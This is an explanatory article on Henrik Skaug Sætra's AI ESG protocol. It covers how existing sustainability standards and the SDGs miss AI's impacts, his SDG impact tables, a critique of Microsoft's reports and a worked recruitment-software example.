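# Henrik Skaug Sætra's AI ESG protocol for corporate reporting on the impacts of AI

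## Corporate sustainability reporting and what it misses about AI

The AI ESG protocol is a method for companies to assess and disclose the environmental, social and governance (ESG) effects of their artificial intelligence and data. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a political theorist then at Østfold University College in Norway, proposed it in *The AI ESG protocol* (2022). The article appeared online in *Sustainable Development* on 31 October 2022 and then in the journal's second issue of 2023 (volume 31, pages 1027–1037). In the abstract, Sætra describes the protocol as a flexible, high-level tool and says it is needed because there is little information on how AI affects a company's ESG performance and no unified approach to the subject.

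In a 2023 interview, Pondering AI's *AI for Sustainable Development with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra traced his interest in the topic to environmental ethics, political philosophy and a couple of years as a sustainability consultant at the accounting and advisory firm KPMG, where much of his work was advising on ESG. He is now associate professor of sustainable digitalisation at the University of Oslo and heads a research group there on technology and sustainable futures, according to the September 2025 episode notes of Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*. He also runs Pathwais.eu, a risk management business.

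### What companies report, and to whom

An ESG report is a company's public account, usually yearly, of matters that its financial statements do not cover. The environmental part deals with matters such as emissions, energy and waste, the social part with the company's workers, customers and neighbours, and the governance part with how its board and managers run it. Many companies still use an older name, corporate social responsibility, for much the same document.

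Investors have the most obvious use for sustainability reports, since a company's ESG record affects how they value it and how risky they think it is. Some now want to know about AI in particular. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) presents a toolkit, released that April, for questioning a company about its use of AI and judging its commitment to using it responsibly. Customers, business partners, regulators and possible recruits also read these reports. Sætra (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Disclosing the ESG Related Impacts of AI*, observes that investors, partners and customers tend to demand more than the law requires. Companies therefore report partly to comply with the law and partly to win business.

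Sætra repeats a common complaint that sustainability reporting is an "alphabet soup" of competing standards, with few clear guidelines from regulators on which to choose. LASER PULSE's *Environmental Social and Corporate Governance Private Sector Insights* (2023) found that many companies combine several standards and adapt them to their own priorities. Three standards matter most for Sætra's argument, and they differ in purpose.

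The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes the most widely adopted standards for non-financial reporting. It writes them for a company's stakeholders, who include anyone with an interest in what the company does, from employees to local residents. A company that follows the standards reports its economic, environmental and social impacts, both good and bad, which shows what it contributes to sustainable development.

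The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote its standards for investors, and they vary by industry. The management accountants' site CGMA counts 77 industries in 11 sectors, with six of those industries in technology and communications. Each industry has only five or six disclosure topics, 444 in all, according to the IFRS Foundation (2022), the accounting standards body that now licenses SASB's material. According to the Embedding Project's *accountability transparency and disclosure*, SASB chose the topics using evidence that investors in the industry care about an issue and evidence that the issue can affect companies in it. SASB's approach has continued since Sætra criticised it. TechTarget's *10 top ESG reporting frameworks explained and compared* explains that the International Sustainability Standards Board, which the IFRS Foundation set up in 2021, bases its investor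 standards on SASB's and released the first in June 2023.

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals for the whole world, which the United Nations set for 2015 to 2030 and divided into 169 targets. SDG 13, for example, is climate action, and SDG 8 is decent work and economic growth. The goals were not originally intended as a format for company reports, but businesses adopted them, and GRI wrote a guide to using them with two business networks, the UN Global Compact and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. As Sætra sees it, GRI and SASB provide the detailed indicators that regulators and financiers need, while the SDGs express broader hopes that governments, business and civil society share. But he acknowledged to Pondering AI that because so many governments had to agree on the goals, the text gives less emphasis to subjects that are controversial in some countries,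 such as democracy and LGBTQ+ rights.

### Deciding what is worth reporting

A company cannot report on everything, so it begins with a materiality analysis, in which it decides which issues matter enough to include. It typically asks its stakeholders what concerns them and looks at where its activities have the most effect. The result depends heavily on how materiality is defined. Under the narrower definition, which SASB used, an issue is material if it could affect the company's finances. Double materiality also includes issues through which the company affects the world, even if they don't affect its finances. Boston College's *ESG Bulletin 2024* (2024) notes that several regulations now require companies to consider both kinds of effect.

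Suppose a bank's loan-scoring software wrongly rejects a few hundred creditworthy people in a poor district each year. The bank loses a little interest, too little for any investor to notice. If it considers only its own finances and expects no lawsuit or fine, it can reasonably leave the rejections out of its report. Under double materiality, it would also have to consider the people it turned away, who may have lost the chance to buy a home or start a business.

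Companies have a good deal of freedom in deciding what to report. LASER PULSE found that even firms using the same frameworks may understand materiality differently. Sætra pointed out in 2021 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission let companies determine which information was material, whereas European authorities were introducing mandatory obligations. Companies that decide for themselves how much to disclose have a conflict of interest, because disclosure might embarrass them.

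### Why a complete report can leave out AI

Sætra's central claim in 2021 was that none of the existing standards adequately captures how AI affects sustainability. He explains that their indicators have to be general so that an investor can compare, for example, a bank with a steelmaker. He does not dispute that a comparable snapshot of each company is useful, but he argues that it is too coarse to show the risks that come from AI. Bose (2020), in *Evolution of ESG Reporting Frameworks*, describes the same problem from the investor's side, as a trade-off between standardised information, which is cheap to supply and widely wanted, and the more nuanced information an investor needs to outperform the market.

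Part of the problem is that the indicators describe the company as a whole and, as Sætra told Pondering AI, do not separate out the technologies a company uses or the activities it uses them for. Two of the measures he mentioned as suitable for every company are greenhouse gas emissions and board diversity. A company's total emissions can include those from the electricity used to train and run AI models without showing how large they are. The number of women on its board does not show whether its recruitment software marks women down.

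A company can start from a list of indicators, collect only the data they require, and then check whether it complies. Sætra grants that this approach has some uses, but it is a poor way to discover unexpected effects, because nobody looks for an effect that has no indicator. He proposes that the company first ask what good and harm its AI does, and only then work out which indicators those effects belong under.

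Researchers in AI ethics worry about biased decisions, surveillance, the manipulation of users, the market power of large platforms and the way automated filtering may polarise public debate. Sætra thinks such issues are "arguably very difficult" to match to the indicators in GRI or SASB, which he attributes to the standards being designed with traditional economic activity in mind. Many of these harms are also indirect, and he adds that general frameworks do not require companies to disclose indirect effects or broader effects on society. A video platform could report accurately on its energy use, staff and board without disclosing how its recommendation system affects viewers' political opinions.

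Sætra draws two consequences from this for how companies behave. A company that has never examined the harms its AI may cause has little reason to start, since its report will pass as complete without that work. A company that has examined them and disliked what it found can leave the findings out. The two reports could look the same to an outsider, even though one reflects ignorance and the other concealment.

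Sætra said in the interview that a company can "check all the boxes" and score well under SASB, GRI and the climate disclosure scheme TCFD without having to explain what its AI does. Companies do mention AI in the written parts of their reports, where no template applies. Sætra had read the sustainability reports of Google and Microsoft, and he complained that in these passages "they brag about everything good they're doing" and face no pressure to set out the possible downsides. He does not think appeals to conscience will change this. By his own account he is sceptical about human nature, and he would rather have rules and disclosures that let shareholders punish bad conduct than hope for corporations to behave ethically.

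The reasoning about incentives seems sound, since some companies will skip a difficult analysis if their report counts as complete without it. The claim that *none* of the standards is adequate is more ambitious and less well supported. Sætra does not check GRI's or SASB's indicators one by one to see which AI harms each would catch. He puts a detailed examination of the frameworks outside the scope of the 2021 article and writes that their specifics "are not what is important here", though they do matter to a claim of this kind. He argues instead from the general design of the standards, his reading of a few companies' reports, and one striking example from SASB.

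### SASB and business ethics

SASB stated that business ethics issues were "not likely to be material" for the technology and communications sector. Sætra replies that business ethics is at the core of any evaluation of AI's impacts. If he is right, companies that build AI could probably have skipped the most important topic under investors' main reporting standard.

The sentence is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Sætra takes it from Bose and not from a SASB document, so its original context is missing. "Business Ethics" is also one of 26 general issue categories in SASB's *Materiality Finder*, and it may not cover everything an AI ethicist would call ethics. Competitive Behaviour, for example, is a separate category. A judgement that Business Ethics is immaterial for technology companies therefore does not apply to Competitive Behaviour, even though the abuse of monopoly power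 is among the ethical concerns Sætra raises about the industry.

He is fair about this, and goes on to list what SASB did consider likely to be material for the sector:

- energy management
- customer privacy
- data security
- employee engagement, diversity and inclusion
- product design and lifecycle management
- the sourcing and efficient use of materials
- competitive behaviour

Several of these bear directly on AI, and Sætra agrees that they are material for companies that develop or use it. But he thinks SASB's list is not detailed enough to cover AI's less obvious effects.

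When SASB invited comments on its draft standards for the technology and communications sector in 2013, it justified its topics by arguing that regulators and customers were watching closely how companies handled customer data, and that a more diverse workforce would help companies innovate and serve diverse customers (Sustainable Brands, *SASB Standards for Tech & Communications Sector Now Open for Public Comment*). Both arguments concern effects on the company, as one would expect in a standard for investors. This focus captures many problems, because mishandling data often hurts the company too, but it is much less help to people who have no dealings with the company. Someone whom a shop films and identifies with face-recognition software, for example, is not a customer of the firm that made the software, and it is hard to see where the firm would report on them under "customer privacy".

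### A complement to the existing standards

Sætra wants companies to keep using general standards such as GRI and SASB and to complement them with something more specific to AI. He writes that the 2021 article is not a criticism of any particular standard. He encourages companies to include the resulting findings in their ordinary GRI or SASB reports, and expects that they will. GRI has already published a guide that links its standards to all the SDGs and their targets, so a company that starts with the SDGs can use it to find the matching GRI indicators.

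He likewise told Pondering AI in 2023 that companies should be able to connect the protocol itself to the metrics they already report under GRI and SASB. He said finance firms that compare large numbers of companies want rankings and percentages and have no time for the details of each one, so they will keep using the general indicators, however well or badly those cover AI. As a consultant, he had also found that companies understood AI ethicists' concerns much more easily when he presented them as risks and opportunities, in terms the companies already used. He thought a completely separate system for AI would be much less accessible.

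Adding another framework to an alphabet soup of reporting standards is somewhat awkward, and Sætra is aware of the danger. In 2021 he saw a second soup "in the making" among the many rival labels for socially responsible AI. Connecting the new tool to existing standards reduces the extra work for companies but does not remove it. Someone still has to find out what the AI does before a company can report anything under a GRI indicator, and the 2021 article used the SDGs for that first task.

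## Using the Sustainable Development Goals to find AI's impacts

Sætra published the 2021 framework that July, about six months after the more theoretical article on which he based it. That article, *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals* (Sætra, 2021), used the goals to sort the benefits and harms of AI for the world as a whole. The framework applies the same ideas to a single company that has to write a report.

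### AI as part of a larger system

Much of the enthusiasm about AI and sustainable development is based on individual success stories. For example, a researcher shows that a tutoring program helps pupils learn and counts this as progress towards SDG 4, quality education. Sætra calls this kind of analysis "isolationist". He accepts that the program may well help those pupils, but he also wants to know who controls it, who can afford it and which languages it works in. Modern AI depends on large data sets and a lot of computing power, and a few companies and countries control both. If they build tutoring software mainly for their own profitable markets, education could improve and become more unequal at the same time.

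Sætra separates direct from indirect effects. AI affects a goal directly when its use changes something the goal covers, for example by making firms more productive and so adding to economic growth (SDG 8). It has an indirect effect, which Sætra calls a ripple effect, when a change in one goal leads to a change in another, as when that growth goes mostly to the rich and increases inequality (SDG 10). He leaves out benefits that could have come about without AI, such as the banking that mobile phones have brought to many people in developing countries.

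The other distinction is between effects at the micro level (individuals), the meso level (groups, firms or regions) and the macro level (whole societies or economies). In *Technology and Sustainable Development*, a book he edited in 2023, Sætra illustrates these levels with the arrival of snowmobiles among the Skolt reindeer herders of Lapland. An individual herder could gather reindeer more effectively. A group with more money might have bought snowmobiles sooner and gained an advantage over its neighbours. For the society as a whole, snowmobiles might have brought economic growth, but also unemployment. Someone who looked only at the individual herder would see a better tool and miss these possible wider effects.

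The boundaries between the levels differ somewhat between publications. In the February article, inequality within a country is a micro effect, but in the 2023 book the micro level covers only individuals and the macro level can be national. Two companies could easily assign the same effect to different levels.

### Five groups of goals

In the February article, Sætra sorts the 17 goals by how much AI affects them, whether it does so directly, and how far the effects spread to other goals:

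- Group 1, high impact with large ripple effects: decent work and economic growth (SDG 8); industry, innovation and infrastructure (SDG 9)
- Group 2, direct effects that also spread to other goals: health (SDG 3); education (SDG 4); cities (SDG 11); peace, justice and strong institutions (SDG 16)
- Group 3, direct effects with limited ripples: gender equality (SDG 5); reduced inequalities (SDG 10); climate action (SDG 13)
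- Group 4, high impact that is mainly indirect: poverty (SDG 1); hunger (SDG 2); responsible consumption and production (SDG 12)
- Group 5, little or no direct effect and limited indirect effects: water and sanitation (SDG 6); energy (SDG 7); life below water (SDG 14); life on land (SDG 15); partnerships for the goals (SDG 17)

Sætra thinks innovation, which falls under SDG 9, is AI's most important contribution "bar none", and that most of what AI does for other goals comes through it. If AI helped scientists develop a hardier crop, he would count the direct benefit under innovation and treat any reduction in hunger as a ripple effect. Otherwise a single discovery could count as a separate success under hunger, poverty, health and several other goals.

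The grouping is Sætra's own judgement, based on his reading of the literature, and he calls the conceptual framework tentative. Some placements are debatable. He puts SDG 17 in group 5 because he expects AI to play only a supporting role there, for example in monitoring whether countries comply with agreements. Yet he also writes that a few powerful nations' control of AI should greatly concern anyone working towards that goal, which suggests that the effect is more than minor.

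### Why Sætra does not count targets

Sætra wrote the February article partly to correct an earlier, more optimistic study. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) concluded that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 targets (79%) and could hinder 59 (35%), with some targets included in both counts.

The ten authors acted as their own panel of experts. For each target, they searched for published evidence that AI helps or hinders it. A colleague who had not taken part in the search then reviewed the result, and they discussed it until they agreed. One published study was enough to establish a link. They also repeated the analysis with studies weighted by type of evidence, giving a weight of 1 to a study with good data and general application and 0.25 to a purely theoretical one. This lowered the positive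 share from 79% to 71% and the negative share from 35% to 23%.

Sætra objects that this is "more of a counting game" than an analysis of AI's overall impact. A trivial benefit to one target counts as much as a severe threat to another. He also points out that evidence of a benefit is often evidence of a possible harm. Launderers, for instance, can use a model that detects money laundering to learn how to avoid detection. And he thinks the method favours whatever researchers can measure, although many of AI's indirect, long-term consequences are impossible to document this way.

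The objection about size seems right, and the weighting does not resolve it, because the weights reflect the quality of the evidence, not how much good or harm is at stake. A rigorous study of a tiny benefit counts four times as much as a theoretical paper about a serious danger.

But Vinuesa and colleagues are more cautious than the figure of 134 suggests. They warn that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news, that harms may take longer to discover, and that many of the positive studies were done in laboratories or used small data sets or prototypes. Sætra also overstates his case on poverty by attributing AI's benefits almost entirely to economic growth. Vinuesa and colleagues mention that AI can also find poor areas in satellite images so that aid can reach them. Sætra doesn't measure the size of AI's impacts either. Readers can check a list of targets and references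 more easily than one author's overall judgement, and he accepts that both approaches are necessary.

### The table for each goal

The core of the 2021 framework is a set of tables, one for each goal. Each table has a short summary of the company's total impact on the goal in the centre, positive impacts on the left and negative impacts on the right. On each side, the company answers guide questions at the micro, meso and macro levels. The outer columns, headed "Ripples to", list other goals that these impacts may affect. A cell at the bottom, "Ripples from", lists goals through which the company indirectly affects this one.

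Sætra published a sample table for SDG 8. Its contents, in paraphrase and with the levels as rows, are roughly these:

| | Positive side | Negative side |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Does AI help to monitor respect for workers' rights, or give people access to decent work? | Does AI increase surveillance of workers, or change their work through automation? |
| Meso | Do the business, its region or its sector grow, and do minorities benefit? | Do differences between groups increase, and does the growth exclude some people? |
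| Macro | Does AI contribute to sustainable economic growth? | What greenhouse gas emissions do the systems cause? |
| Ripples to | Poverty, health, innovation and infrastructure | SDGs 3, 5, 10, 13 and 15 |

The bottom cell gives SDG 4 and SDG 9 as examples, since better education and more innovation can both lead to growth.

The guide questions come from AI ethics research, which someone has to sort by goal and level. Sætra suggests short, intermediate and comprehensive sets, and versions for particular industries or uses of AI. He hopes this will bring together business researchers, who sometimes neglect ethical problems, and AI ethicists, who sometimes neglect benefits. For example, some business researchers recommend recruitment software as a way to remove human prejudice from hiring, while many ethicists warn that such software has biases of its own.

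Sætra gives the example of an AI system that makes workers more efficient. The business becomes more profitable and grows, which is a positive meso effect on SDG 8. The system may also worsen conditions for individual workers, a negative micro effect on the same goal. If the system is proprietary, it could increase inequality, a negative macro effect on SDG 10. A company that reported only its growth would be accurate about that effect but would omit the two negative ones.

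The table brings these effects together, but Sætra doesn't explain how a company should weigh them, such as how much extra profit would make up for closer surveillance of staff. He gives no scale for severity and no rule for combining the two sides into the summary in the centre. This is a notable gap because he criticises Vinuesa and colleagues for treating small benefits and large harms alike. Speaking to Pondering AI about climate change, he said construction pollutes so much more than computing that even a fairly small reduction there could justify a sizeable increase in emissions from AI. A company would need figures for both the reduction and the increase to make that argument.

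### Choosing which goals to analyse

A company does not have to complete all 17 tables. Sætra recommends a standard process that starts with a situation analysis, with interviews inside and outside the company, a review of research on AI's impacts, and a SWOT analysis (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats). The company then carries out a materiality analysis to find the goals its stakeholders care about most, and those it affects most directly and could choose to affect differently.

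The emphasis on direct effects makes the work manageable but fits poorly with the rest of the framework. Sætra's main argument in February was that many important effects of AI are indirect. A software firm might reasonably select SDG 8 and SDG 9 and leave out inequality, which it affects mostly through those two goals. The "Ripples to" column partly guards against this omission because inequality should still appear there, but only as an entry in another goal's table, without its own guide questions.

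On the Pondering AI podcast, Sætra described a more informal version for companies that are just starting. They can bring technical and strategic staff together, list what the company does with data and software, and ask which goals each activity relates to and what its downsides might be. He expected some companies to discover good work they had never thought to report, though he did not expect the exercise to produce a state-of-the-art sustainability report.

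Companies can print the completed tables in their sustainability reports, put them in an appendix or online, publish only a written summary, or not publish them at all. Sætra warns that a summary could easily lose the benefits of the tables' structure, and it would also make it easier to leave out the right-hand side.

### Microsoft as an example

To show what the tables would change, Sætra examined how Microsoft had reported on AI. He chose the company because it is a large developer of AI and he already knew its reports, and he looked at comparable companies to make sure that it was not unusually good or bad. Two of the three documents he used were yearly reports, Microsoft's *2018 Corporate Social Responsibility Report* (2018) and its successor (Microsoft, 2019), which covers the year to June 2019. The third, *Microsoft and the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (Art and Emejulu,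 2020), goes through all 17 goals.

In its 2018 report, Microsoft described almost all its major products as infused with AI, so a full account of AI's impacts would need to cover most of the business. The company predicted that AI would help with education, healthcare and poverty. It also acknowledged "complex ethical questions" about jobs, privacy, inclusiveness and fairness, and mentioned investments in tools to detect bias. But Sætra found no account of how that work was going or what the company planned to do next. The contents list shows a single page on the SDGs, near the end.

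The 2019 report shows the SDG symbols on its chapter title pages and briefly explains Microsoft's six principles for AI, which include fairness, transparency and accountability. Sætra found very little in either report about specific harms that Microsoft's own systems might cause, and nothing about the risks to the company if it neglected them.

The 2020 report is the most detailed about the goals and, for Sætra, the most telling. He quotes its description of technology as "a powerful force for good". Its chapter on SDG 8 opens with a plan to help 25 million people acquire digital skills. Sætra acknowledges that Art and Emejulu set out to highlight Microsoft's contributions, not to assess its overall impact, so it is a little unfair to fault them for not doing so. The report is also less naive than the quotation suggests, since they write elsewhere that technology is "not a silver bullet"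 and has to be used responsibly. His complaint is stronger against the two yearly reports, which readers would expect to be more general.

Sætra thinks the success stories are true but incomplete. Microsoft wrote about using AI to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) without mentioning that people also use AI to make them. Software that tracks animals for conservation could also help hunters find them.

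With the tables, Microsoft would have had to report positive and negative impacts together. Under SDG 8, it could list convenience and productivity for workers, higher profits for companies and a contribution to economic growth. It would also list the possibility that employers use its 365 office software to monitor and control their staff. Under SDG 5, it could discuss both the bias in AI systems and the chance that AI will reduce human bias. Its story about using AI to study glaciers would appear next to AI's emissions, which contribute to melting glaciers.

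The Microsoft case convincingly illustrates what the reports left out, but it does not test the framework. Sætra did not complete a full set of tables for Microsoft, and he supplied the missing harms himself from his knowledge of AI ethics, so the case does not show what Microsoft's own staff would have written about negative impacts. He wrote that the framework was not yet complete and that he was still developing the full tables and their questions.

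Sætra (2022) continued this work in *AI for the Sustainable Development Goals*, a 120-page book with chapters on economic, social and environmental development. He told Pondering AI that the book pairs questions about AI's benefits with critical ones. For example, a company that claims its product is good for education also has to ask whether the product is accessible to all groups.

### The SDGs as a yardstick

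The SDGs are practical for this job because every UN member state has agreed to them, many companies already use them, and they cover far more than the usual indicators for investors. Sætra told Pondering AI that an "ethical audit" of a company's activities would be "exceedingly broad", whereas the SDGs provide a limited number of specific areas to examine. The goals can also be demanding. SDG 8 calls for growth that is sustained, inclusive and sustainable, so a company cannot claim to support it merely by pointing to higher sales.

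Reaching broad agreement on the goals meant muting controversial subjects such as democracy. In the 2023 book, Sætra notes that the word "democracy" occurs only once in the UN document that sets out the goals, and not at all in the goals and targets. SDG 16 calls for representative institutions, but he points out that these need not be democratic. A company whose recommendation system polarises voters could discuss this under SDG 16, though the text would offer little guidance. Vinuesa and colleagues likewise call the SDGs "a political compromise" and want people to use them alongside human rights agreements.

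Privacy is a more serious omission for a framework about AI. Sætra admits that none of the goals deals with it adequately unless a loss of privacy leads to unjust or discriminatory results. If a company's face-recognition system makes more mistakes with women than with men, the company can report this under SDG 5. Making the system equally accurate for everyone would solve that problem, but nobody would have any more privacy than before. SASB, though narrow, at least lists customer privacy and data security. This is a good reason to use the SDGs together with the existing standards, as Sætra recommends, and to add human rights and moral theory, as he proposed in February.

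Sætra also sees a bias in the goals in favour of technology. Many of them are based on the assumption that new technology will solve problems that technology often helped to create. A company that starts from the goals may find it easier to describe what its AI could contribute than to ask whether it should use AI at all. The goals can also conflict, and Sætra cites research finding that action on climate change might undermine 12 of the others. A table can show such a conflict, but managers still have to decide which goal to prioritise.

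The SDGs run only until 2030, and Sætra expects new goals to follow. Companies that have sorted their findings by goal may then have to sort them again. Sætra framed his 2022 protocol in terms of ESG, the headings companies and investors were already using.

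## The four steps of the AI ESG protocol

The protocol ends with an action plan, which the 2021 framework lacked, so a company also has to decide what to do about the impacts it finds. Sætra writes in the abstract that he hopes the protocol will make companies more aware of their impacts, improve AI governance, and help companies communicate with stakeholders.

### Capabilities, assets and activities

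The article's full title lists three things for a company to assess: its AI "capabilities, assets, and activities". In the February 2023 interview with Pondering AI, Sætra suggested that a company look at its capabilities in gathering data, developing software and using software, and then at its activities. On this reading, a capability is something the company can do with AI or data, and an activity is something it actually does. An asset is presumably something it has, such as a customer database or a trained model, which would fit Sætra's description of AI and data in the abstract as "key strategic resources".

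The distinction between assets, capabilities and activities affects what a company reports. A supermarket chain might keep records of what its loyalty-card holders buy. Those records are an asset. Being able to work out from them which customers are probably short of money is a capability, and sending those customers advertisements for loans is an activity. If the chain assessed only its activities, it would have nothing to report until it sent the advertisements, even though hackers could steal the records at any time and a new manager could decide to use the predictions. Listing only its assets would not be enough either, because the chain could use the same records to order more accurately and throw away less food.

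### From description to action plan

The outline of the procedure comes from the researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who led the work on the investor toolkit released in April 2024. They summarise the protocol as four steps:

1. an initial descriptive statement
2. a main impact statement
3. risks and opportunities
4. an action plan

Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, call Sætra's reporting framework "action oriented", which fits the last step. The content of each step is mostly inferred from the step's name, the abstract and Sætra's other work.

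The initial descriptive statement probably covers which AI systems and data the company has, what it uses them for and whom they affect. The company needs an inventory to write it. Besides technical and strategic staff, Sætra suggested involving the board and someone with a little sustainability experience who knows how people in that field use its terms. The mix makes sense, since engineers may not know why the company bought a system and managers may not know what it does.

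A board would probably struggle to do this alone. In the pilot study *Board-level AI literacy as a missing governance capability*, boards and executives scored near the bottom of the scale on auditing AI. This suggests that the exercise needs technical staff, although the study did not measure the quality of companies' disclosures.

Suppliers are another difficulty. Thomas and colleagues mention that Intel needed more than four years to understand its supply chain, which had over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries. They argue that AI supply chains are even more complicated, and that some of the worst harms occur early in them, for example to miners and the low-paid workers who label training data. A company that describes only its own use of a system will have no reason to consider those workers in the second step.

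The main impact statement would set out the most important good and bad effects of each listed system under environmental, social and governance headings. Sætra's SDG tables could help with this. The company would have to select these effects, and its selection depends on whose interests count. Sætra recommended double materiality in the interview, so the statement should include serious harm to outsiders even if it costs the company nothing. For the third step, the company needs a short list of effects and a rough idea of their size, because a risk manager can do little with a statement that the software "may raise fairness issues".

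In the third step, the company would work out what those effects could lead to. A biased system might bring a lawsuit, and a system that saves energy might attract customers. The abstract mentions one such risk, noncompliance with current or coming regulations. In the interview, Sætra also listed climate risks, fiscal risks, risks from stakeholders' demands, and transition risks, or the risks of losing out as the economy and its rules change.

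Companies had found these terms easiest to understand when Sætra was a consultant. A company that already manages risks also has people and meetings for doing so, which means a concern about bias can go to someone whose job is to deal with it. Sætra's interviewer, Kimberly Nevala, worried that familiar risk methods might restrict what companies look for. He replied that the methods already work reasonably well and that double materiality helps to widen them.

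*TAI-PRM*, a framework for managing the risks of AI projects, makes a different objection, that ESG metrics are designed for investment analysis and may not suit tracking AI risks inside a company. This seems right for engineers, who need to know which version of a model failed and on what data. A company could still use the protocol to show its board and investors which risks are serious, but it would need more detailed records to manage them.

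In the action plan, the company would then state what it intends to do about each important risk or opportunity, who is responsible and by when. If the company publishes the plan, readers can check the following year whether it did what it promised. This only works if the third step identified specific risks, because a promise to "continue to promote responsible AI" is too vague to check.

### Tiers and short answers

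Sætra also told Pondering AI that he wants reporting in three tiers. The first consists of general indicators for all companies, such as board diversity. The second and third are more detailed and cover the company's sector and its particular activities. The tiers may be a later idea, since they appear in neither the abstract nor the CSIRO team's summary, and Sætra spoke of the protocol as something he was still working on.

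The activity tier is the more original part, because SASB already varies its standards by industry. A bank and a steelmaker may both use software to choose whom to interview, and a tier for activities could let them answer the same questions about it. Thomas and colleagues point out that ESG analysts look at whole companies, whereas most AI audits test individual systems, and that there are few usable measures of AI's harms for a company as a whole. Questions about an activity might help with this problem, since they fall between those two levels.

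Sætra thinks investors need numbers, but he would add key questions that require a brief written response, for example on how the company governs its AI and where readers can find more information. If asked who can overrule its fraud-detection software, a bank might answer, "Any branch manager, who must record the reason." An answer this short is easy to find and to compare with another bank's, and much harder to pad than several pages on responsible innovation.

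His preference for some written answers is consistent with his argument, earlier in the same interview, that not every part of human life can become data. He also argued that people who rely only on measurement easily come to believe that only measurable things matter. He wants the written answers to complement the metrics in GRI and SASB.

### A worked example: recruitment software

This example and its figures are invented and do not come from Sætra. A US firm receives 10,000 job applications in a year, 6,000 from men and 4,000 from women. It uses software from an outside supplier to choose which applicants to interview. The software shortlists 1,200 men and 560 women, or 20% of the men and 14% of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's.

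In the descriptive statement, the firm states what the software does, who supplies it, what information it uses and whether a recruiter ever looks at the applications it rejects. It also gives the four numbers above. The firm may not know how the software scores people, since it didn't build the software. *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* (2024), which draws on interviews with companies, recommends that they consider responsible AI when they buy from others. Before signing the contract, the firm could have insisted on a right to test the software. If the supplier will not explain the scoring, the firm should say so in its statement.

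The impact statement has to address the difference in rates. If the software had shortlisted women at the same rate as men, 800 women would have been on the list, 240 more than there were. With this many applicants, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is not clear from the numbers. More of the men may have had a qualification the job really requires, or the supplier may have trained the software on the records of past employees, most of them men, so that it now favours applications like theirs.

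Burrows (2026) is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against discrimination at work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The firm could start by comparing the scores of men and women with equal qualifications. It should also find out how many women its recruiters shortlisted before they had the software. If they shortlisted even fewer, the software may be an improvement, though not yet a fair system. The statement should also include the time the software saves recruiters.

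The third step identifies the risks and opportunities that follow from this. The firm may be missing good candidates, so fixing the software could improve its hiring. It may also face legal trouble. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For this firm, 80% of the men's rate is 16%, which would mean selecting 640 women, and it selected 80 fewer.

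That legal risk is now uncertain. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The dispute is over disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The EEOC has since proposed to withdraw the guidelines and, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Experts quoted in Maurer's (2026) *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* still advise employers to keep checking for adverse impact.

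This shows what can go wrong when a company treats ethics only as a risk to itself. If the guidelines disappear, the firm could reasonably lower its estimate of the legal risk and move the software down its list, even though the women's chances of an interview would not have changed. Under double materiality, the firm would have to keep the problem in its report because of its effect on the women.

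For the action plan, the firm could give its head of recruitment three months to test the software on past applications, have recruiters review a sample of the rejected ones, and promise to publish the shortlisting rates again next year. It could also commit to dropping the software if the supplier cannot explain the gap. A target of 0.80 would be a poor substitute, because the firm could reach it by adding 80 women to the shortlist by hand, without learning whether the software measures anything relevant to the job.

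A board-diversity figure would reveal none of this. Suppose five of the firm's ten directors are women. The firm would report 50% and probably score well, whether the software had shortlisted 800 women or none. Even the share of women in the whole workforce would change slowly, since new recruits are usually a small part of it.

### Flexibility and comparison

The protocol is flexible enough for companies of very different sizes. A small firm that has bought one piece of software might need only a page or two for all four steps, while a company like Microsoft could write a separate assessment for each major product.

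Sætra defended this kind of flexibility to Pondering AI on pragmatic grounds. He said philosophers may write treatises on what AI does to people, but these are little use to a local council considering AI for its decisions, or to the developers of a new system. Forcing one approach on everyone, he said, would leave it "overwhelming, or underwhelming". He also thinks most questions about AI are old, which is a reason to use the methods companies already have.

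But flexible reports are hard to compare. Suppose a rival firm has the same applicants, software and shortlist, but reports only that 32% of the people it shortlisted were women. That is accurate, because about 32% of the shortlist is 560 women out of 1,760 people. It also sounds much better than a ratio of 0.70, and readers cannot calculate the ratio from it unless they know how many women applied. An investor who compared the two reports might well prefer the rival.

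The activity tier could solve this problem if every company that used recruitment software had to report the numbers of applicants and shortlisted candidates by sex. Someone would have to write such requirements for hundreds of activities and keep them up to date. Sætra called his approach "tentative", and the example suggests that much of its value to investors depends on this unfinished work.

A common template would not be enough for some effects. In a second interview later in 2023, Pondering AI's *Environmental & Social Sustainability w/ Henrik Skaug Saetra*, Sætra said that there was no good standard measure of AI's environmental impact and that estimates for ChatGPT varied wildly. Two companies could honestly answer the same question about emissions and still produce figures that aren't comparable.

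Pragmatism is therefore easier to justify when a company uses the protocol internally than when it uses it for disclosure. Managers who want to find problems in their AI need a procedure that suits their business, and they care little whether other firms follow the same one. But investors and rejected applicants depend on what the company chooses to publish.

The company also assesses itself, as is common with tools of this kind. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) examines a list from the European Commission's expert group that organisations use to rate their own AI systems against seven principles. An advantage of self-assessment is that staff know far more about their systems than outsiders do, but they may prefer not to share what they know. Of the companies interviewed for *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG*, 40% had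 internal policies on responsible AI and only 10% disclosed them, though a policy is usually less embarrassing to disclose than a list of harms.

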